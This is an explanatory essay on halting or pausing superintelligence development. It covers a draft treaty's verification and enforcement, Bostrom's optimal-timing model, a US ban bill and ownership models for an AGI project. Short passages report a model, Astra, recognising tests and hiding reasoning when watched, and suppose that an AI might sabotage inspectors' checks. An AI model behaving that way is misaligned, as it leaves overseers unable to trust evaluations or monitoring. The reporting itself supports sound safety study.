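The threefold estimate is uncertain. The drafters took it from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, but that the true figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen months. Over five years, efficiency would improve 20 times at the slow end of that range and 4,096 times at the fast end. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would be 1,024 times over the same five years.

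All these figures come from years in which developers were spending heavily on research. A halt would slow progress by driving away money and staff. Scher (2026), one of the drafters, guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a legal ban would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress fell to a tenth of its old pace, five years would bring a 1.7-fold improvement instead of a 243-fold one. Progress might not fall that far, because a single idea can make a large difference. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, made training about seven times more efficient.

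Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across many sites, which would help people evade inspection. Members may not fund, publish or teach research that the Technical Body has prohibited. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or weather forecasting, would remain legal. This distinction would be hard to enforce, since a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one. The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits on computation effective.

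### Checking on researchers

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency keep in touch with AI researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In June 2026, Scher examined 28 such measures, from code reviews to sting operations. He considered whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects.

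Few people can advance the frontier, which helps inspectors. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands, and the drafters think a few hundred are probably critical. Governments could notice if many of them disappeared from public life. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because physicists in the West had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

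Small experiments are hard to detect. Scher cites a study of the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher working in secret would eventually need more chips to test them. If the researcher used a monitored data centre, inspectors reviewing the code could spot a method not on the approved list. They could not do this if the whole project ran in a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

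Automated research would make that problem worse. Someone with enough hidden chips and a capable model could run thousands of copies of it instead of recruiting scarce experts, any of whom might reveal the project. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Inspectors could also use AI to screen code and conversations for prohibited work, and people would probably object less to constant monitoring of AI systems than of scientists. But a clever user might trick the inspectors' AI, or the AI might sabotage the checks itself. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

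### Secret programmes and mistaken inspectors

Article X protects people who report violations and offers asylum to them and their families. If each person on a secret project has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent for a project of 200 people and 18 per cent for a project of 20.

One per cent may be far too optimistic for a police state, given how long the Soviet Union kept its bioweapons programme, Biopreparat, secret. Scher suggests paying informants, as the American financial regulator does; it has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The drafters warn that governments might see such payments as bribes to citizens to betray their country.

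A member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection. The accused country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and faces at most twenty such inspections a year. But the Council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory or a ruling that it had broken the treaty, leaving no neutral judge to settle a dispute between them. The drafters partly compensate by giving both governments all the data the Technical Body collects, which their intelligence services can compare with their own.

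Inspectors could also make honest mistakes. They might accept a new training method as harmless because it came from a medical project, or mistake a military computer for a hidden AI cluster. Article XI gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That is very quick for diplomats, but a large data centre could pass the training limit several times over in five days. A shorter deadline would help catch more cheats in time but leave less time to discover a false alarm.

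### Enforcement by force

A halt also has to restrain countries that never joined. The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders, and could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence. Members could buy and use chips under supervision, which would give other countries a reason to join.

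If these measures failed, Article XII would let any member act on "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The member could seize chips, sabotage a project with a cyberattack or bomb a data centre. It would have to treat force as a last resort except in an emergency, limit harm to civilians, explain its action publicly and stop once the danger had passed. The treaty would rule out annexation and regime change, and members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that followed these rules.

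The drafters argue that states would use force against such a threat anyway, and that an explicit warning is more likely to deter other states from creating one. This is plausible for a small country with one conspicuous data centre, but much less so for a nuclear power, which could respond to an air strike by going to war. A country outside the treaty would also not have promised to tolerate an attack.

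A leader could also be wrong about the evidence, as happened before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Under Article XII, a government could attack and face a review by the Council afterwards, and the United States or China could veto any criticism of its own attack. Majority voting would be a better safeguard against overreach, though it could not undo the damage from an attack.

A country could also make the opposite mistake and abandon the treaty because it wrongly suspected a rival of cheating. Article XV requires a country to give a year's notice before leaving and to hand over or disable all its large clusters during that year. It would remain open to attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. But a superpower that left because it distrusted the others would be unlikely to surrender its chips to them. The drafters mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the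 United States and China shut down each other's chips. These would make withdrawal harder, but a hacker or a false alarm could trigger them.

The drafters argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the treaty. Whether it would depends on how much danger the treaty itself adds. Suppose a halt lasts thirty years and superintelligence is perfectly safe afterwards. The total risk would stay below 10 per cent only if the chance of an equally terrible failure, such as a secret misaligned superintelligence, averaged less than about 0.35 per cent a year. A nuclear war over a mistaken strike would probably leave survivors, so it would be less bad than extinction, but still terrible. The halt could still be the better choice, especially for someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the alternative.

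### Who decides when it ends

The treaty has no end date, and its fifteen articles include no conditions for lifting the halt. In their commentary, the drafters suggest keeping it until alignment researchers have years of success in solving problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

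Under these conditions, people could mistakenly end the halt too early or keep it too long. Researchers might agree on a method that works on weaker systems but fails on a superintelligence, which they could not safely test it on beforehand. Or they might never agree, and the halt could become permanent by default. The United States and China would both have to consent to ending it. The Statement on Superintelligence requires strong public support, but the drafters' suggested conditions do not include it.

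### Political support in late 2026

The drafters acknowledge that no government has the political will for such a treaty. They propose that the United States and China start with limited promises, such as not using AI to attack each other's power grids, and then share information and test inspection methods before agreeing to a halt. *If Anyone Builds It* advises against smaller first steps that let research continue, because the situation may not become clearer before it is too late. But starting with a full halt would require rivals to trust inspection methods that nobody has yet tried.

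Support for a ban has since reached the US Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes them as leading progressives. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. That threshold is ten times the treaty's upper limit, but the department's secretary would adjust it every year. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

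The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the MIRI treaty would end once governments considered development safe. The ban would apply only in the United States, although Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill calls for international agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. The drafters' estimate suggests that without those agreements, an American ban would gain the world about six months.

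Both versions of the bill went to committee. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the proposal when the new Congress meets in January. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban to top her party's agenda from the first day. But the Trump administration opposes even compulsory licensing of new models, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a presidential veto.

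Public concern about AI is broader than support for this remedy. Sanders cited figures showing that 91 per cent of Americans think AI needs safeguards and 73 per cent fear it could threaten humanity's survival, according to Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. A person can want safeguards without wanting a decades-long halt. Landes similarly notes that the roughly 33 local measures restricting data centres that voters passed in November were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

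Public opinion may change suddenly after an accident, but the treaty might work less well by then. In 2025 its drafters thought it would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but they warned that better algorithms, more widely scattered chips and AI capable of doing research could weaken it. Once developers had trained a model that was dangerous merely to run, limits on training would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor what everyone did with existing models, which the drafters say might be impossible.

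## A short pause before deployment

If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, a halt lasting decades would lead to some deaths as well as prevent others. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long people should wait. In many of the cases he models, developers do best to move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause for a few months or years before putting it into general use.

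Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will probably die within months. Waiting for a better surgeon makes the operation safer but lets the disease progress. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might prevent most deaths from illness and old age.

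He counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work. He also leaves out questions he calls arcane, such as whether digital minds have moral status. He assumes a single launch date for simplicity, although developers would more likely release such a technology in stages.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts by comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in a given year. If medicine could keep everyone at that level for good, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Suppose launching today carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once. It still raises life expectancy if

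(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which gives *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent

Bostrom has said it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable on this basis. The calculation ranks a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years slightly above 40 fairly secure years, and he notes that few people would accept even a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting until the system is safer.

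### How long to wait

To include that option, Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a constant proportion each year. The delay that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy is then

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *t*\* is the delay in years, ln is the natural logarithm and *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if developers launched today. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before a launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 (0.025) and *m*₁ at 1/1,400 (about 0.0007). The speed of safety progress is *r*. If research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), so progress of 10 per cent a year gives an *r* of about 0.105. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

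With an initial risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, that expression comes to 1.07 and the best delay is about 8 months. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, it comes to 2.68 and the delay is about 9.4 years. The formula gives these delays for other values:

| Initial risk | 5% progress a year | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months |
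| 20% | None | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 18 years | 13.8 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

Very fast progress shortens the pause because researchers soon finish most of the work, and very slow progress can shorten it too because waiting then achieves little.

If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent, however high it was at first. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting would deprive about 2 per cent of the population of a very long life. A government that followed the formula would therefore launch with an almost one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

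Officials would also have to estimate the initial risk correctly. If the true figure is 50 per cent but they believe it is 20 per cent, they wait 8 months and launch at a risk of 47 per cent. The average person then loses about 174 years of life expectancy compared with the best delay. If the true figure is 20 per cent but they believe it is 50 per cent, they wait 9.4 years instead of 8 months, and the average person loses about 87 years. With these figures, underestimating the risk does twice as much damage as overestimating it, even in a model that ignores future generations.

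Officials have little expert agreement to work from. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviews the commentator Prakash Narayanan, who puts the risk of human extinction by 2050 at "literally zero". In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If disaster means extinction and safety improves by 10 per cent a year, the formula implies that Narayanan should launch today and Christiano should wait until the mid-2030s.

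The formula also exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. A death rate of 2.5 per cent would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day add up to only 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If the death rate before launch is set at 0.8 per cent, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk rises from 8 months to almost 11 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because today's population would die at a faster rate as it aged, but still years rather than months.

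Bostrom finds that the 8-month delay becomes 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, because distant centuries of life count for less. The wait is also longer if people are averse to gambling with their lives, and shorter if they expect a much better life after the launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens it too, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

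### Why a late pause may buy more safety

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety research will not proceed at a constant pace. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers can deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before large-scale use.

During Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems and have to guess which safety methods will work on stronger ones. In Phase 2, they can run the actual system in confinement, increase its abilities gradually, look for faults and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for a few weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. He then expects several years at roughly the Phase 1 pace, followed by very slow progress because researchers will have solved the easier problems.

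Suppose, using invented figures, that a year of research removes 10 per cent of the risk before AGI exists and 60 per cent in the first year afterwards. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, a one-year pause would lower it to 18 per cent if taken early and to 8 per cent if taken late. Bostrom finds that a late pause of months or a few years is best across a wide range of assumptions. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since it can even be worth hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the period when research achieves most.

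The length of the pause could depend on what researchers find. In one version of the model, nobody knows whether the risk at the start of Phase 2 is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or something in between. Researchers test the system each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and it fails with a probability equal to the risk that remains. Developers launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Such tests would usually expose a very risky system, but a single pass would do little to distinguish a system with a 10 per cent risk, which would pass 90 per cent of the time, from one with a 20 per cent risk, which would pass 80 per cent.

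Real tests may be less informative still. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. If a dangerous system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, repeating the test makes people more confident without giving them better evidence.

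Theft is another risk of a late pause. Christiano thinks that if a developer built very powerful AI and then held it back, there is a good chance someone would steal the system or the methods for making it. If thieves took a copy two months into a one-year pause, the remaining ten months of research would make only the original safer. He would rather pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready.

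The world might also become more dangerous during Phase 2. Systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or provoke a war between states, which would be a reason to keep the pause short. Good anti-ageing treatments would be a reason to lengthen it. If doctors were about to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, Bostrom reckons that people who waited 50 years would face a lower risk of death than they now face in ten.

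### Three kinds of pause

In the first kind of pause, a leading developer acts on its own, using some or all of its lead over competitors to make its system safer. This requires no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. The rival might also agree to stop if the danger were obvious. Bostrom finds this kind relatively attractive, but notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. According to Rodriguez, each week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. The leader also has to recognise that it needs to pause, so this kind offers no protection if the leader wrongly believes its system is safe.

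A government moratorium could last longer and would bind every company in the country. It could also create a useless bureaucracy, move the work into the armed forces or help a leader already in office seize unlimited power. Bostrom thinks a moratorium that officials adopt for practical reasons would be easier to lift than one that follows a mass campaign against superintelligence. But if officials can quietly end a moratorium, the public has less control over when it ends. A government could instead allow AGI once it met certain safety standards. Bostrom thinks that might be better in theory, but officials would struggle to define the standards precisely enough.

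An international prohibition could bind rival states, and it would close the national security loophole if it covered military projects too. But if every country enforced it strictly, nobody could continue the work even after the ban had served its purpose, and if enforcement were loose, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative states. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as they approached dangerous systems, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. That would be easier to verify than a treaty permitting some training runs, because inspectors can tell from a data centre's power use whether it is idle, without finding out what it computes.

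### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Four of them could happen even if no pause takes place. If people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, those who gave them lose credibility. A campaign may draw governments' attention to the strategic value of AI and so intensify the race. It may turn some supporters violent and polarise the public until careful policy becomes impossible. AI companies may respond by closing ranks, playing down the danger and sidelining safety researchers.

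Three more problems come from bad timing or design. People may decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse to repeat it when it would help. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) quotes a similar worry, that after a pause now "people still won't understand what's at stake". Poor regulations may slow useful products and keep staff busy with paperwork without reducing the real risks. An exemption for national security may shift research from companies to the military, which would probably be more secretive and more interested in weapons, and perhaps less competent at alignment.

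Five other things could go wrong during a pause. AI work may go underground or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. Parties to an international agreement may cheat, or come into conflict after accusing one another of cheating. A recession may make people pessimistic and more inclined to fight over what they have. The world remains exposed to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might have reduced. Governments may use the enforcement system to move towards totalitarian rule.

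The remaining two problems concern how a pause ends. The first is that if chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, developers may make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ends, before society has had a chance to adapt to weaker systems. In an extreme case, people could by then run dangerous AI on home computers. The second problem is that the pause might never end.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, and some are unlikely to occur together. A pause that drives development abroad, for instance, will not also deprive the world of superintelligence forever. Several also depend heavily on how long the pause lasts. If algorithms improved at a rate that made them 243 times more efficient over a five-year pause, they would become only 1.7 times more efficient in six months. The list is therefore a stronger argument against a long pause than against the short one Bostrom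 favours. He adds that an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could still do some good, for example by attracting money for safety research.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears a slump after a pause instead of a leap. On this view, recent progress depends on a rush of investment that would be hard to restart once it stopped. That is plausible for a pause with no end in sight, but investors would have less reason to leave if they knew that work would resume in six months.

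### Pauses that never end

Opponents of an indefinite pause, which is effectively a halt, point out that some moratoriums have long outlasted their original terms. The one on recombinant DNA ended within months. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month shutdown of its oldest nuclear reactors, and they never reopened. The country closed its last reactors in 2023. A government can also produce much the same result without a ban. Nuclear plants are still legal to build in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements.

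Opponents of a pause on AI expect it to last. If developers had to prove a system safe before resuming, they might never succeed, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions. Better chips and algorithms would also make the jump in capabilities after the pause more dangerous, which would give governments a reason to extend it. Training would become cheaper, so more people could break the rules. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens because each haven profits from staying outside any agreement, and a country that developed AGI alone might profit far more. The opponents conclude that after a few decades only something like a global police state could keep the pause in place.

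Bostrom describes two further ways a pause could drag on. Leaders could keep postponing the launch date, as a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water may keep putting it off for another minute. The people in charge may also always be fairly young and healthy, with decades left to wait. By the time they are old, successors with their own reasons to wait will have replaced them. He thinks competition would usually prevent such delays, but an international body in sole charge would face none.

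A long pause may still be justified, though. If after ten years researchers still cannot tell whether a system is safe, the original reason for pausing remains. Governments could set an expiry date to stop the pause continuing through inertia, but on that date developers could launch a system that was still unsafe. Ending the pause only once a safety condition was met would avoid this, but, as with the MIRI treaty, researchers might never agree that anyone had met it.

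### Future generations, consent and unproven medicine

The case for hurrying is much weaker if future generations count. In 2003 Bostrom himself calculated that if possible future lives matter as much as present ones, a delay of more than ten million years would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. When Steven Levy of *Wired* objected that nobody else would be born after an AI catastrophe, Bostrom replied that his new paper is about what would be best for people who already exist, according to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*.

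Critics answer that people who already exist care about what happens after they die. Many want their children to have happy lives and humanity to continue, and counting only their own years of life leaves this out. Bostrom has said that he treats the person-affecting view as one voice in a "moral parliament" of theories, not as his complete position. He also argues that governments act more as if they serve current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. But governments do make some provision for later generations, such as planning to contain nuclear waste for centuries.

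Another criticism concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also represent the share of humanity expected to die. The first calculation then treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Most people would find the second choice monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replies that his calculation shows only when life expectancy rises. He adds that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same.

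The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Some people do not want to live for 1,400 years, for religious or other reasons, yet the model counts the extra centuries as a benefit to them too. Bostrom acknowledges that interests conflict, since older and sicker people have more reason to favour an early launch. He thinks people's concern for their children and for their parents may roughly cancel out. That helps estimate the best date for the population, but it doesn't establish who has the right to choose it. A moratorium raises the same problem, because a person dying of cancer cannot opt out of the delay.

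The medical benefits are also speculative. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* notes that Bostrom offers no clinical evidence that people could live so long. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk in the first calculation would fall from 97 per cent to 33 per cent. The best delay in the 20 per cent case would rise from 8 months to almost 11 years. A model that counts only years would also record a long life as a success even if a ruler had used obedient AI to enslave the person living it. Bostrom accepts that if longevity medicine advanced without superintelligence, that would be a reason to wait longer.

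He defended the 1,400-year figure in an interview on *The a16z Show*, released on 19 November 2026, calling a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". He reasoned that superintelligence might prevent accidents and other deaths as well as ageing. He also said the choice between speed and safety was difficult and depended on many factors. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Люди зможуть жити до 1400 років*, he said that more time could in theory make the transition safer, but that millions of people die in each year of delay.

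Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he had suggested on Joe Rogan's podcast in July that a brief slowdown just before superintelligence is reached could make it much safer, according to Shortform's *#2525*. He doubted that a voluntary slowdown was feasible, given commercial pressure on companies and competition between the United States and China.

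## Who should own the project

During a pause just before launch, the owner of the finished AGI would test it, guard it against theft and probably decide when to end the pause. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) compares four possible owners: a single government, as in the Manhattan Project; a joint research body like CERN; a consortium of states like Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network; and one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. He tentatively prefers the last.

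| | National project | CERN-style body | Intelsat-style consortium | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | One country's taxpayers | Member states | Member states, plus companies that buy equity | Private and public investors |
| Who votes | Nobody outside that government | Member states | Member states, according to investment | Shareholders, according to their class of share |
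| Who can stop the work | The government | The members' council | The members by vote, or founders with a kill switch | The company or its host government |
| How it treats rivals | Shuts them out | Can invite them to join | Rewards those that stop frontier training and cuts off the rest | Invites them to buy shares |

### Projects that governments own

A national project could spend public money on a huge scale, keep its secrets and stop at a single order. But only one government could give that order. In Congress, only a handful of leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Truman learned of it after Roosevelt died. If officials working in that kind of secrecy decided to launch an AGI, nobody would be entitled to object. Rival states would have no share in the gains and a strong reason to start their own projects.

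CERN's members pay for their physics laboratory roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote in its council. An AGI laboratory run this way would be fairer than a national project, and other great powers might find it easier to accept. But unlike CERN, which publishes its results, it would have to keep unfinished models from spies while employing people from dozens of countries. It would also be harder to fund. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while William MacAskill estimates in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that the largest AI training run may cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

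Even a well-funded joint laboratory would face competition from companies and national projects unless states banned all other frontier development. Bostrom suspects that states willing to agree on such a ban might equally leave the work to one company with global shareholders, though he admits they might trust a joint laboratory more. Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines a more inclusive project, with a single AGI under a global agency supported by the United Nations, the engineers' association IEEE, governments and companies. He sees large possible benefits but lists ten difficulties, including the centralisation of power and resistance from the private sector.

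### Votes in proportion to investment

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar take their model from satellite communications instead. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to own a satellite network jointly. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the network. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans had to win over at least some of the Europeans. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for certain decisions fell to 8.5 per cent, which those three countries could supply, so Europe could only delay these decisions.

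The members took two years to reach this agreement, and their satellites covered the world by 1969. The members then renegotiated the terms, as the Americans had promised, and from 1973 the new rules capped the American vote at 40 per cent. The United States had given up control of an important technology more or less on schedule. But it had expected its lead to shrink, whereas an AGI project's lead might grow. The arrangement also did not prevent competition, since the Soviet Union set up a small rival network, Intersputnik.

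MacAskill's version for AGI would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. For a $1 trillion training run, the United States would have to contribute at least $520 billion and the other founders at least $150 billion. Other countries and companies could buy 23 per cent. The project would reserve the last 10 per cent for countries that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members.

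Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the Americans could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Companies could own equity but not vote with it. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough for a two-thirds majority. Only the need for the founders' consent would then stop it from making major decisions alone, and MacAskill's draft treaty omits that condition.

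Forethought's plan relies on hardware to deter the United States from taking over. Half the computing would take place in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also keep part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it without six of the founders. MacAskill adds that this depends on whether it is technically feasible. The encryption would protect a stored model better than a running one, because today's chips generally have to work on decrypted numbers.

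Members would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the upper limit in the MIRI treaty. Non-member countries in good standing would get cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose all trade in AI. China could join, but not as a founder, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make China more likely to join.

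### A company that anyone can own

Under open global investment, companies would continue to develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Legal and practical safeguards would make it hard for any state to seize these companies. Their boards would meet more often than those of ordinary companies and have better means of internal oversight. Each company would work under safety rules set by its host government, or in partnership with that government. States would add whatever international agreements they could reach.

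Much of this already exists, which Bostrom considers an advantage. In mid-2025 the public could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, although a few people held controlling stakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private, and small investors could usually buy into them only through listed companies that had invested in them. A stock market listing would have required these developers to disclose information that rivals could use, and might have loosened their founders' control.

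Different classes of share could ease that last worry. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns the same profit, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares, but only citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy class B or C, and founders might receive class C. If a company issued 90 class A shares, 9 class B and 1 class C, the class C share would carry 1,000 of the 1,180 votes, or about 85 per cent.

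Bostrom would encourage even strategic rivals to invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. In the example, a country that bought 20 class A shares would receive a fifth of the profits but only 1.7 per cent of the votes. That might satisfy a pension fund, but probably not a government that wanted a say in how the company used superintelligence. American law would also have to change or allow exceptions, because a federal committee can block foreign investments on security grounds, and sanctions exclude some countries altogether.

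A successful AGI company would tempt its host government to seize it or tax it heavily, because it might make enormous profits while employing few voters, and the public might blame it for unemployment. Bostrom proposes several defences. Leaders could promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares, ideally in laws and treaties. The company could lobby, as arms makers do, and put some of its intellectual property in overseas holding companies. It could also spread its data centres over several countries, so that a government that seized the headquarters would get only part of the business.

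His most elaborate defence is a shared switch. Nine countries, for example, would each send coded messages to the company's American data centres, which would run only while messages from at least four countries kept arriving. No country could stop the work alone, but if the United States took over the company, any six could shut the data centres down by stopping their messages. They would have to act before American engineers found a way around the switch.

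These defences against seizure may also prevent the host government from shutting down a dangerous system, which Bostrom counts on it to do. If the company kept copies of its model in five countries, an American shutdown order would apply only to the copies in the United States. Storing the model in more places would also give thieves more opportunities to steal it.

### One company or several

Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one AGI company or several. In the single-company version, the host government would subsidise the company, make it harder for competitors to get advanced chips, and let the company buy those competitors despite antitrust law. As in the race model, a company with no close competitor would have time to stop and test its system.

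On the other hand, several companies would probably charge lower prices, and no single board would control the technology. An investor with equal stakes in all of them would also gain little from a race, since one company's success would come partly at another's expense. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500 index. They could in principle press every developer to slow down at the same time. But if they misjudged the risk, their mistake would affect the whole industry.

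In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Forethought researchers Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single project would give thieves fewer targets, but it might also innovate less, and China might respond by speeding up. They were very uncertain, but their best guess was that merging the projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. In 2026, MacAskill tentatively supported merging them, provided that several democracies controlled the merged project.

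### What the inequality figures measure

Bostrom argues that an American national project would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity, although people may assume that a national project would be more democratic than a company because citizens elect the government. He compares national and company ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

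Suppose every American had an equal share of the project and nobody else had any. Line up the world's people from the smallest share to the largest and plot the running total. The line stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of people and then rises steadily to 1 over the last 4.2 per cent. The area beneath it is a triangle of ½ × 0.042, or 0.021. The Gini coefficient is

1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958

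Bostrom rounds this to 0.96. The coefficient for the world's wealth is about 0.89. Shares are more concentrated than other wealth, so he estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. That makes share ownership slightly more equal than the national project.

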